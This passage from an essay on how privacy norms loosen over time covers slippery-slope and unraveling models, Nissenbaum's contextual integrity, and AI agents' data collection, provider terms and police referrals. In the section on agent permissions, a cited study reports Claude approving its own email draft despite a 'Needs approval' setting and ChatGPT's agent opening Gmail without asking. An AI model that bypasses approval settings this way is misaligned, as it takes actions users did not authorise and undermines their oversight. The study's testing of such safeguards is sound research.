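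These experiments contradict the idea that people will concede anything if the requests escalate slowly. They are weaker evidence against the idea that tolerance grows gradually over years. Survey questions come moments apart, so people still remember the first when they reach the last, and each one requires a decision. Someone who walks past a few more cameras every year may forget how few there used to be and never has to agree to any of them. A better test would introduce the same monitoring system all at once in one group of homes and over many months in another, then compare how many people still objected at the end.

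The experiments also suggest that tolerance can grow through comparison, because a very intrusive practice can make a milder one look acceptable. This may have happened to the drivers, whose phones already tracked them heavily before they bought the car. A large intrusion might also make later, smaller ones easier to accept, since sorting camp photos seems harmless next to Clearview AI. But people do not always judge by comparison alone. The effect of question order changed when Acquisti and colleagues prompted participants to think about privacy beforehand.

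Seeing others take part in surveillance may also make people more tolerant of it. In a TikTok trend, users film attractive strangers and ask viewers to identify them. Gilbert, Wei and Kotut (2025), in *TikTok, Do Your Thing*, analyzed 1,901 comments on 60 of these videos. Supportive comments outnumbered disapproving ones by 883 to 310, and viewers identified 19 people. The researchers argue that such trends normalize surveillance between peers, as users copy one another's videos and treat the search as a shared romantic game. However, they collected only the top-ranked comments and had no earlier sample for comparison, so their figures show that approval was common but not whether it had grown.

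### When the next use is cheap

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those people originally accepted. Social Security numbers are a classic American case. When the government introduced them, it assured people that they would not serve as national identity numbers, but once the numbering system existed, it was tempting to use it for many other purposes.

Cost is a large part of the explanation. As Hartzog and colleagues note, the legal scholar Harry Surden argued that practical difficulty often protects privacy so well that nobody thinks to pass a law. When technology removes that difficulty, no law is in place to protect privacy instead. Justice Alito made a similar point in *Jones* about the cost of following a car for weeks.

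In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh showed how an installed system can lead to a more intrusive one even if nobody's values change. He imagined a vote on putting video cameras on street lamps. Under the modest plan, police would recycle the tapes every day and use no facial recognition. Under the broad plan, they would keep the tapes and add facial recognition. 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want only the modest plan, and 60% prefer the broad plan but would settle for the modest one. Before the cameras are installed, 30% of each pro-camera group votes no because of the expense.

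| Voters | Modest plan, before cameras exist | Broad plan, before cameras exist | Broad plan, after cameras exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras (20%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Want only the modest plan (20%) | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefer the broad plan (60%) | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favor | 56% | 42% | 60% |

At first the broad plan would lose with 42% of the vote, but the modest plan wins with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears and the broad plan wins with 60%. The 14% who wanted only the modest plan helped bring about the outcome they opposed. If they had foreseen this and voted no, the modest plan would have failed with 42%, and they would have lost cameras they considered useful. Volokh suggests that a constitutional limit on the broad plan, or cameras incompatible with facial recognition, would let them support the modest plan without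 helping the broad one pass later.

This slope requires a majority that already favors the broad plan but is held back by its cost. If only 45% of voters preferred the broad plan and 35% wanted just the modest one, the modest plan would still pass with 56%, but the broad plan would later fail with 45%. Falling costs can remove a limit based only on expense, but they cannot by themselves overcome a majority that objects in principle. In practice, officials or companies often expand a system without a vote, so a majority may not get the chance to object.

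Ring's history shows how quickly a system can acquire a new use. Customers bought the doorbells to see who was at their own door. By August 2019 the company had partnered with 400 police forces, and by January 2021 with more than 2,000 police and fire departments, according to news reports that Hartzog and colleagues cite. The police did not have to pay for or install the cameras. New uses can also appear inside a single home. The domestic workers feared that a crying detector, which parents might install for their baby's sake, would become a record of the nanny's performance without any change to the camera.

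Volokh warns that proving one policy caused the next is usually very hard, since the second might have come anyway. A first step can also backfire by energizing opponents or working so badly that voters become skeptical of going further.

### When refusing costs money

Sometimes people who would rather not be watched accept monitoring because others already have. Economists call the underlying process unraveling. When sellers with the best goods prove their quality, buyers become suspicious of sellers who offer no proof, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to prove theirs. In 2011 the law professor Scott Peppet applied this argument to privacy. He warned that once some people disclose personal information for a benefit, those who stay silent look as if they have something to hide.

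Suppose an insurer covers four drivers whose expected accident costs are $400 a year for Ana, $600 for Ben, $800 for Carla and $1,000 for Dev. The insurer charges only enough to cover its costs and can't tell which drivers are riskier, so it charges everyone the average, $700. It then offers a tracker that records how they drive. Anyone who accepts pays their own expected cost, and the rest pay the average for those without a tracker. Each driver dislikes being tracked and will accept it only to save more than $150 a year.

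| Drivers with a tracker | Price without a tracker | Who accepts next |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | Ana, who saves $300 |
| Ana | $800 | Ben, who saves $200 |
| Ana and Ben | $900 | Nobody, since Carla would save only $100 |

Ben turns down the tracker at first because it would save him only $100, and he would pay $150 to avoid being tracked. After Ana accepts, the price of refusing rises and he accepts too, although he dislikes tracking as much as before. He is now worse off than at the start, because he used to pay $700 without a tracker and now pays $600 with one. Carla keeps her privacy but pays $900, more than her driving costs the insurer, because the insurer cannot distinguish her from Dev.

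The process stops at Carla because she values her privacy enough to refuse the tracker. If none of the drivers minded the tracker, she would accept it too, and the insurer could then work out Dev's risk without tracking him. The process can also stop if the law forbids insurers to use such data to set prices, or if enough safe drivers refuse on principle. In that case, insurers could infer little about how someone drives from a refusal, and the price without a tracker would stay close to the original average.

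Some of the drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed had made a bargain like Ana's. To get Tesla's test software, they often had to let the company score how hard they braked and how aggressively they turned. This shows that people will accept monitoring for a benefit, but it does not show unraveling, because drivers who refused only went without the software. Unraveling would also require that refusing make their existing terms worse, as Ana's choice made Ben's worse.

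## When a looser norm is a loss and when it is justified change

Suppose that in twenty years nearly every driver has a tracker, including people like Carla who once paid extra to avoid one, and nobody complains. Most of them have never driven without one. Has the insurer wronged any of them? They all expect the tracker, and few would bother to remove it. But some of them, or their parents, agreed to it only because refusing had become expensive.

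### The argument from acceptance

Someone who thinks the drivers have no complaint could argue like this:

1. Privacy norms are social facts, so what they permit depends on what people in a society accept.
2. People have adjusted to the tracker, so the norm now permits it.
3. Watching wrongs someone only if it breaches an expectation that the norm supports.
4. The tracker therefore wrongs nobody.

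Norms are social facts, but an established norm can still be a bad one. Before the Ballot Act of 1872, voters in British parliamentary elections announced their choices in public, and officials recorded them in poll books. Everyone knew the custom, but a landlord could still use it to punish a tenant who voted the wrong way. Nissenbaum, in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that a secret ballot protects democracy as well as the individual voter, because an election depends on people's own preferences. If she is right, public voting was a bad norm even while people accepted it.

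People can also adjust to surveillance without accepting it, for example by keeping things from the sensors, as participants in the Helsinki experiment did. And even if nearly everyone has adjusted, those with the most to lose, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner, may not have.

The premise about expectations has the same ambiguity that Justice Gorsuch found in the *Katz* test, because an expectation can concern what will happen or what ought to happen. The premise is false if it concerns what will happen. Passengers on a bus route known for pickpockets expect theft, but the thief still wrongs them. The premise is more plausible if it concerns what ought to happen, but then people's adjustment to the tracker doesn't show that the expectation has gone.

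Still, the argument is partly right, because some privacy harms depend on convention. In Norway, anyone with a national login can look up what a neighbor earned, and a Norwegian whose salary becomes known is probably less embarrassed than an American would be. If everyone came to regard some fact as ordinary, revealing it might no longer hurt anyone. Other harms do not depend on convention. A violent man who learns his former partner's address is just as dangerous in a society where everyone shares addresses freely.

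Norwegians did not accept every version of this openness, either. Since 2014, people have been able to see who looked up their tax details. Searches fell sharply after that change, evidently because many people were willing to look only if the person they looked up would not find out.

A defender of the argument could point out that the law sometimes allows a wrong to become lawful with time. Under adverse possession, someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. But the occupation must be open, and the owner must have had years in which to sue. If the same conditions applied to surveillance, long acceptance would do little to justify a practice unless people knew about it and had a real chance to stop it.

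### A presumption that a new practice can defeat

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) proposes a presumption in favor of established norms. An analyst first describes the new practice as a flow of information and compares it with the norms of its setting. If the practice changes the parties, the type of information or the terms of transfer, it is a "prima facie violation", meaning a violation unless someone can justify it. Its defenders can do so by showing that it is morally better than the practice it replaces, but not merely by showing that people accept it.

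The comparison has three layers. The analyst first asks who gains and who loses, including how power shifts. The analyst then considers wider moral and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and democracy, and finally asks how well each practice serves the purposes of the setting.

Doctors depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain infectious diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum defends this on the ground that preventing disease is part of what medicine is for, rather than on the ground that other people's interests outweigh the patient's. The same purpose counts against sharing medical records with employers. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that patients who fear such sharing may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own.

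The answer is less clear when people disagree about what a setting is for, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that a setting's purposes are often the most contested thing about it. The tracker serves car insurance well if the purpose is to charge drivers what they cost the insurer, but if the purpose is to share risk, the tracker works against it by sorting drivers into ever finer groups.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis, a law professor, argues that this openness would be a serious problem in court. Judges applying the theory would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and much else, with no ranking among them. They would also have to choose how to describe the setting. For example, Nissenbaum compares searching the web to research in a library, where readers expect confidentiality, but Google might reply that its users are customers, or even the product it sells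 to advertisers. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, warns that someone with bad intentions could manipulate an evaluation based on the theory.

### Whether the theory must approve whatever becomes conventional

A deeper worry about any theory that starts from convention is that it may describe norms without giving us a way to judge them. Nissenbaum calls the first stage of her own theory "inherently conservative" because it flags every departure from established practice, and she recognizes that the theory would have this problem if it went no further. A harmful practice would count as a violation when it was new and as acceptable once it had become conventional.

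Her three-layer comparison is meant to avoid this, but an analyst may never reach it. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, gives a short version of the procedure that requires evaluation only when a flow breaches a norm or no norm clearly covers it. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. An insurer's tracker would therefore get a full evaluation in its first year and perhaps none in its twentieth, even if it recorded the same things.

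Diamantis predicts that this would produce a ratchet. A company that loses a privacy case can change the practice slightly and try again, but if it wins, the practice continues and eventually becomes part of the social background against which judges assess the next case. By then, he argues, the theory "has few tools" for undoing the earlier decision. This is a prediction about what would happen if courts adopted the theory, not a finding about courts that have. He also acknowledges that every competing theory might be worse.

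Nissenbaum's reason for favoring established norms suggests a partial answer. She presumes that they reflect "a settled accommodation of diverse interests". She admits that this may be naive, since some norms exist only because they suit powerful people, and she hopes that careful evaluation will expose such cases. But then a norm should lose the benefit of the presumption if one party created it by taking away everyone else's alternatives. Carla's case fits this description, because nobody negotiated a compromise with her and refusing simply became harder.

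On this reading, an analyst has to know how a norm came about before giving it any weight, which requires more historical evidence than most courts have. The analyst can also evaluate an old practice directly. Nissenbaum now thinks an evaluation does not need an earlier practice for comparison, so a driver could still ask, twenty years on, whether the tracker is fair, even if nobody remembers cars without one.

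### Consent, resignation and endorsement

"Acceptance" can mean consent, resignation or endorsement. People consent to a practice when they give permission, know roughly what it covers and are able to refuse. They are resigned to it when they stop objecting because objecting seems pointless. They endorse it when they think, on reflection, that it is good.

Ana consented to the tracker to get a lower price, but she didn't endorse it, because she disliked it. A commuter may endorse cameras on station platforms without having consented to them, since nobody asked her. A Tesla driver who puts up with the cabin camera may be resigned to it, even if he once clicked "agree".

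Consent can permit a company to watch only the person who gave it, so the woman who let an AI agent read her messages did not consent on behalf of the friend having chemotherapy. Widespread endorsement is a reason to think that a norm has changed for the better, although the people who endorse the change may not be the ones it harms. Resignation is not a reason to think that monitoring is permitted or that the norm has improved. Usage figures usually don't show whether people consented to monitoring, endorse it, or are resigned to it.

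Companies mostly rely on consent, which they obtain by giving people notice and a choice. Nissenbaum objects that this is only a procedure. A company that tells people what it is doing and lets them refuse can claim to have respected their privacy, whatever it does with the data. The choice is also less meaningful when refusing means doing without something people need, as the majority in *Chatrie* recognized.

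### When people come to like what they cannot avoid

Endorsement can also result from pressure. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox's taste changed because its options did, without the fox noticing the cause, and it might want the grapes again as soon as it could reach them. Elster contrasted this with learning, as when a person tries living in the country and discovers that she prefers it. She will probably still prefer it when she is free to move back to the city.

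The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to see it as something that could change. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether society has treated them justly, because deprivation can lead people to want less.

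Based on Elster's contrast, the insurer could test whether the drivers' acceptance is adaptive by offering the old average price to anyone who gives up the tracker and counting how many do. That offer might not be enough, because people who have never known an alternative may not think of wanting one, as in Nussbaum's example. Drivers might need to spend a few months without the tracker before choosing. Those who then asked for it back would give much better evidence that they endorse it than those who never had it removed.

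Discounting people's acceptance of monitoring as adaptation risks paternalism. Anyone who dislikes a popular practice can say its supporters have merely adapted to it, yet the person in a tracked car is usually the best judge of whether the tracker bothers her. Adaptation can also be healthy, as when someone who moves to a noisy city stops hearing the traffic. It deserves more suspicion when the party that removed the alternatives profits from it.

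So acceptance under pressure still has some weight. The drivers' contentment is good evidence that the tracker no longer distresses them, and a regulator should hesitate before banning it for their sake, but it does little to show that the insurer was entitled to pressure them. The silence of the domestic workers described earlier, who had not even adapted, has almost no weight.

### The case for letting norms change

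Some alarm about new technology fades for good reasons. In 1890, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy", two years after Kodak began selling a simple hand-held camera. They noted that people once had to sit for a portrait, so contract law could deal with a photographer who misused the picture. Now a stranger with a portable camera could take one secretly, with no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis therefore wanted the courts to protect privacy directly.

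They were right about the gap in the law, and people still object to hidden cameras and intrusive reporters. But hardly anyone today thinks a tourist needs permission from every person in the background of a holiday photograph. People are probably not just resigned to being photographed this way. Cameras became so cheap that people who appeared in others' photographs often took their own, so the benefits and harms fell on much the same group.

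The law also preserved part of the older norm. In 1902, New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without asking her. The following year, the state legislature banned using a person's picture in advertising without written consent. This tightened the limit on one profitable use of pictures, even though the limit on taking them had loosened.

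Keeping the old norm in full would have done harm that nobody could have foreseen in 1890. In May 2020, a teenager in Minneapolis filmed a police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, and prosecutors later used the video at the officer's murder trial. If photographers had needed their subjects' permission, the officer could have refused it.

Such a rule might also have sustained itself, because people who rarely saw candid photographs would have kept finding them shocking. Jacobi and Jaeger call this ossification. This kind of loss is hard to detect because nobody sees the benefits of a practice that never developed.

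In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) argues that the conservatism of Nissenbaum's theory might be a problem when technology raises new kinds of moral issues, for which old norms may be a poor guide. Nissenbaum would accept part of this. She does not think novelty is wrong in itself, and she notes that some established flows of information resulted only from what older technology could do.

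Some new monitoring is meant to protect the people it covers. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an AI security agent that watches a household's devices. The agent also needs monitoring, and they ask what happens if other people with access to the same data use it for their own purposes. They suggest safeguards including limits on who may read incident records, and retention rules that treat routine data differently from evidence a regulator needs. A household could then gain some protection without accepting every later use of the data.

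### Two cases

The arguments above raise four questions about a looser norm. Who gains from it? Who is worse off because of it? Could those people refuse? Would they have accepted the change if someone had asked them beforehand?

People answer the last question before they have got used to the technology, so their answers don't reflect adaptation. But they also answer it before they know what the technology is good for. Many Bostonians in 1890, for example, might have voted against snapshot cameras. It is therefore worth asking the question again later and, if the answers differ, finding out why. People may have learned something about the technology, or they may simply have lost the option of avoiding it.

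Smart glasses might turn nearby speech into text on the lens for a deaf woman, or show a man the names of strangers on a train.

| Question | Live captions, with nothing stored | Names of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The wearer, and anyone who wants to talk with her | Mainly the wearer |
| Who bears the cost? | People whose speech the microphone picks up | Everyone the camera can identify |
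| Could they refuse? | A companion could, but people at the next table probably could not | Only by hiding their faces |
| Would they accept it beforehand? | Probably | Many would not |

The captions are justified mainly because they restore an ordinary flow of information. A friend who speaks to the woman wants her to understand, and the glasses show her roughly what a hearing person would have heard. The friend loses little as long as the glasses delete the sound and the text immediately. Most people would probably agree to this in advance, partly because they might lose their own hearing one day.

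The result changes if the glasses keep a transcript. The friend would be adding to a searchable record of everything she had said to the woman for years, and the company that makes the glasses might have a copy. The woman does not need that record to follow a conversation, so the case for captions does not justify it. Captioning whispers from across the room would also need a separate defense, since a hearing person could not hear them.

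Nissenbaum has two replies to arguments like "everyone on the train can already see the strangers' faces," which someone might use to defend the other glasses. The first is that cameras can remove reciprocity. Someone who looks at a stranger can normally be seen looking, but a person in front of a camera may not know who is watching. The second is that simple data yields more revealing data, in what she calls the data food chain. A face can lead to a name, and the name may lead to an employer or a home address. Letting other passengers see one's face does not imply letting them find out where one lives.

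Majority support would not settle whether this change is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people live in a town where everyone can use the glasses. For 980 of them, the convenience is worth $10 a year more than the privacy they lose. The other 20 are hiding from someone dangerous, and the glasses do each of them harm equivalent to $400 a year. The total gain is $9,800 a year and the total harm is $8,000, so the glasses pass a simple cost-benefit test, and 98% of the town might vote for them. But the majority would gain a small convenience by making 20 people less safe, which is the kind of unfairness Nissenbaum's second layer should catch.

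Asking people beforehand helps only if the 20 know they are in that group when they answer. Someone who did not know which group she would belong to might accept the risk because she would gain $1.80 on average, but someone who already had a stalker would refuse. Still, society cannot let everyone who would lose from a change veto it, or norms would hardly ever loosen. A refusal should count for more when the harm is severe and when a different design would avoid most of it.

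Such a design seems possible here. A man with face blindness, who cannot recognize even close friends by sight, could wear glasses that name only people who have agreed to it. He would get most of what he needs, and the 20 strangers could stay out of the system. The camera would still have to scan every face on the train to find the people who had agreed, so the strangers would be protected only if the glasses immediately discarded all other scans.

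## AI agents that observe the people they serve

An AI agent mostly collects information about the person it helps, which makes it easier to justify than glasses that identify strangers. Its users chose it, benefit from it and can stop using it. But they may not realize how much it collects, and the provider can change how it uses that information after users have come to rely on the agent.

### What an agent learns by booking a trip

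Suppose a man asks his AI agent to book a long weekend in Lisbon for himself and his sister. He has connected the agent to his email, calendar and files, and turned on its memory, which carries details from earlier chats into later ones.

| Source | What the agent needs | What else it may take in |
|---|---|---|
| His request, typed or spoken | Dates and budget | Why he wants to get away, or other voices in the room |
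| Calendar | Free days | A hospital appointment and a job interview |
| Email | Past bookings and his sister's plans | Her news about her divorce |
| Files | A scan of his passport | Whatever else is in the folder |
| Device location | The nearest airport | Where he was when he asked |
| Screen or browser | Fares and hotel prices | Messages that pop up while it works |
| Memory | His preference for aisle seats | A panic attack he described in the spring |

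Careful design could reduce how much an agent sees. For example, a calendar can show it only which hours are free. Limiting access to an inbox is harder, because the agent cannot tell which messages matter until it has searched them.

An agent may also send information to other services. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* explains the terms that took effect on July 8, 2026 for consumer users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Claude may send a user's requests and its own output to connected services to act there. Anything it retrieves from them "becomes part of your Inputs", the same category as what the user types. Some connections continue until the user ends them. Anthropic takes no responsibility for what the other services do with the data, and it makes users responsible for having the right to share whatever they give Claude access to.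 Under these terms, the man should check that he may share his sister's emails, but few people are likely to ask a relative before connecting an inbox.

Providers also look for misuse. At OpenAI, automated systems scan what users write, and trained staff read the conversations that the systems flag, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

### What is different about agents

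Unlike a doorbell camera, which needs only one view of a porch, an AI agent becomes more useful with every account its user connects. Users therefore always have a practical reason to give it a little more access.

An agent also immediately interprets what it observes. When police filmed Travis Tuggle's driveway for eighteen months, somebody had to work out what the footage meant, and such labor limits how many people the police can watch. An agent has to interpret an email to use it, so its ordinary work produces an understanding of its user's affairs.

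A single permission can give an AI agent access to parts of life that people normally keep apart. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer survivor whose country lets her leave a past diagnosis off insurance forms. She tells a chatbot that she is afraid the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot draws on its memory and leaves the diagnosis out of her answers, but mentions her routine hospital checks and a career break she took for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates her as a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that every step could be lawful by itself, so a regulator who checked each company separately would find nothing wrong.

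The example is invented, and the woman could have caught the problem by reading the draft closely, but she used the chatbot to save herself that work. When the information moved from a private worry to an insurance form, the condition of transfer, in Nissenbaum's terms, changed without anyone asking her.

Smartphones already hold information from every part of a person's life. But phone apps usually ask for access separately and keep much of their data apart, whereas an agent's purpose is to combine it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act does not adequately protect information when agents work across personal and professional settings. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which it largely defines by intended use, and a general-purpose agent has no single use.

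### Asking for permission

Users could keep different parts of their lives separate if they could decide what an agent may use for each task. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested how well five commercial agents allowed this and compared them with 21 systems that researchers and developers had proposed (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026).

Four of the agents asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controlled a remote browser for which the researchers could find no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval to do so. Even with its "Needs approval" setting switched on, Claude once approved its own creation of an email draft. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

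Claude Cowork, which handles files on the user's computer, let users grant it access to a folder but gave them no way to withdraw that access inside the app. New sessions began without the access, but reopening an old session restored it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only ways to revoke it permanently were to change settings in the operating system or uninstall the app.

Asking users for permission more often may not protect them better. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research which found that people who face too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant more than they mean to. They did not measure this fatigue in their own study, because they tested the agents themselves instead of watching ordinary users. If it applies to agents, one that interrupts the traveler forty times may protect him less than one that asks only about his passport and his payment.

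A provider could instead set the same rule for everyone, such as sending passport details only to recognized airlines. But that would get in the way of customers who like to use a specialist travel agency and be too loose for those who never want to send their passport details.

Most of the 21 proposals were designed to stop an agent that makes a mistake or is tricked. Only one was meant to keep data from the provider. Even if a permission system of the usual kind worked perfectly, the provider could still decide how long to keep the record of the trip and what else to use it for.

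### Have the terms only loosened?

Providers publish their changes with dates, so it is possible to check whether limits on monitoring loosen without tightening again. Microsoft's Recall is the clearest case of a company backing down. Recall periodically photographs a Windows user's screen so that the user can later search for what appeared on it. Microsoft announced it on May 20, 2024. It was originally going to be on by default, according to TechRadar's *Windows Recall will no longer be enabled by default*. Within weeks, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that users would have to prove their presence to see the pictures. Microsoft then also postponed the broad release. The pictures were kept encrypted on the user's computer, and Microsoft did not receive copies.

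The revised Recall was a tightening compared with the version Microsoft first announced, but not compared with 2023, when Windows did not record its users' screens. The announced version may even have made the revised one easier to accept, as a very intrusive survey question can make a milder one seem harmless.

Anthropic loosened its terms the following year. Before August 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Under *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025), existing users had until October 8 to choose whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could continue. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years, about sixty times as long as the 30-day default it had adopted in *Updates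 to our Acceptable Use Policy*, which still applies to users who decline.

Wheeler calls this a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic presents it as giving users a choice. Users did have to choose, which supports Anthropic's description, but someone who had never wanted to think about training now had to refuse it to keep the old terms.

The choice is also only partly reversible. Users can change the setting at any time, and Anthropic does not use deleted chats in future training. But KC and colleagues explain that information a model absorbed in training has no separate record to delete, unlike entries in a chatbot's memory feature, which a person can inspect and delete.

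Anthropic justified the change by the need to improve its models and detect abuse. It did not argue that the practice had become normal, so its notice is not direct evidence of erosion. The 2026 update is closer to such evidence, because PPC Land describes its new passages on connected apps as partly "a legal document catching up with product features already in users' hands". The update also covers identity checks, for which Anthropic may ask for a government ID and a face scan. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer, objected that the policy leaves open what happens to users who decline.

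AI companies differ in their use of advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see, though not at first in the European Union or Britain. As of July 2026, Anthropic still sold no user data and kept Claude free of ads, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

The terms have not moved in only one direction, and some limits have held. But Microsoft changed Recall's default before the public had the feature, when it could still do so easily. None of these companies has withdrawn a looser rule that was already in effect for its users. A handful of well-known changes cannot establish a general pattern, but a ratchet would be expected to appear in rules already in effect.

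### When a provider calls the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after its systems flagged possible misuse, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account.

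The shooting did not cause that change, since O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to several months before the letter. The change may have followed earlier violence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* noted that OpenAI had described its reporting practice amid coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Either way, preventing killings is a new and serious reason to loosen the limit on reporting users, so the change is not erosion as defined here. But it resembles function creep, because a system that scans for breaches of a company's rules now also produces leads for the police.

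With looser criteria, an AI agent reports more dangerous people but also more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a million users are planning an attack. Under strict criteria, the agent reports 5 of them and 20 harmless people. Under looser criteria, it reports 8 of them and 200 harmless people. Catching three more attackers may justify the extra false reports, but the share of reports that are correct falls from 20% to about 4%.

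From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company gave no earlier total for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to charges. It promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, which would make it more open, but it did not commit to publishing those numbers.

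As evidence that referrals help, OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June and his case cannot be one of the 200. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

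Anthropic has reported users as well. In October 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) described the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a man who wrote that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Brinsa does not think Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case, but he objects that it has published no threshold for calling the police, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold has moved.

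Public pressure probably lowers such thresholds more often than it raises them, because a missed attacker makes headlines around the world, while someone the police wrongly visit has good reason to keep quiet. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a law that would require companies to report clear threats and have independent experts judge the difficult cases. The article concedes that such a law might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was unclear. The law would at least set the threshold in a fixed text that a company could not quietly revise.

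### Chat records in court

The government can also demand records. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* allows the company to hand over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The table gives the number of requests reported in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
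|---|---|---|
| Account details, without content | 224 | 620 |
| Content of chats | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content nearly doubled, though user growth may explain some of the increase. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. It volunteered information to the authorities more than 200 times in a single quarter, so the company's own judgment may matter more for ChatGPT users than the rules on what the police can demand.

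*Chatrie* could strengthen those rules. Justice Kagan compared location records to a personal journal. The comparison fits chats even better, since people can reread and delete their chats, and some evidently use them as a diary. Her view that people who opt in do not forfeit protection would also help. Even *Smith* covered only the numbers people dialed, not what they said.

The government could reply that *Chatrie* covers only location, that a chatbot is less indispensable than a phone, and that users deliberately type their thoughts to a company that has told them it may review their conversations. The last argument has some force, but a similar notice from Google did not persuade the majority in *Chatrie*.

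Even if courts fully accepted users' Fourth Amendment claims, large gaps in protection would remain. Police with a valid warrant would still get the chats. The Fourth Amendment would not stop a provider from handing them over voluntarily, and it does not govern private lawsuits. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

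Attorney-client privilege would protect chats more fully, because it can keep a record out of a case even when the police have a warrant. In February 2026, the Justice Department argued that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. According to PPC Land, the department cited Anthropic's data collection and the possibility that the company would disclose chats to the government. Judge Jed Rakoff agreed in *United States v. Heppner* that the chats were unprotected, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan let a litigant who was representing herself withhold her ChatGPT material because it was preparation for her case. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warned that people bring legal and health worries to chatbots because the conversations feel private.

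The Justice Department's argument is a version of the loop in the *Katz* test. If a provider loosens its policy to report more users, the government can cite the new wording to argue that nobody could have expected confidentiality. Kagan's approach would weaken that argument because she gave little weight to terms that most users had not understood, but she was not deciding a question of privilege.

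### Sharing an agent with other people

Other people can sometimes read an assistant's records by logging in. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared AI accounts and interviewed 36. One interviewee counted ten people on the account. Three others, including one who owned the account, did not know how many people used theirs.

The sharers mostly relied on unwritten rules, above all that nobody should read anyone else's chats. They couldn't check whether others followed that rule without breaking it themselves, so they adjusted what they wrote. Song and colleagues point out that a chat reveals more than a viewing history does, because it records half-formed ideas, mistakes and feelings as well as results. The participants came largely from the researchers' contacts and online university groups, so the study cannot show how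 common this is. It does suggest that a norm against looking can survive when looking is effortless, although people don't trust it enough to write freely.

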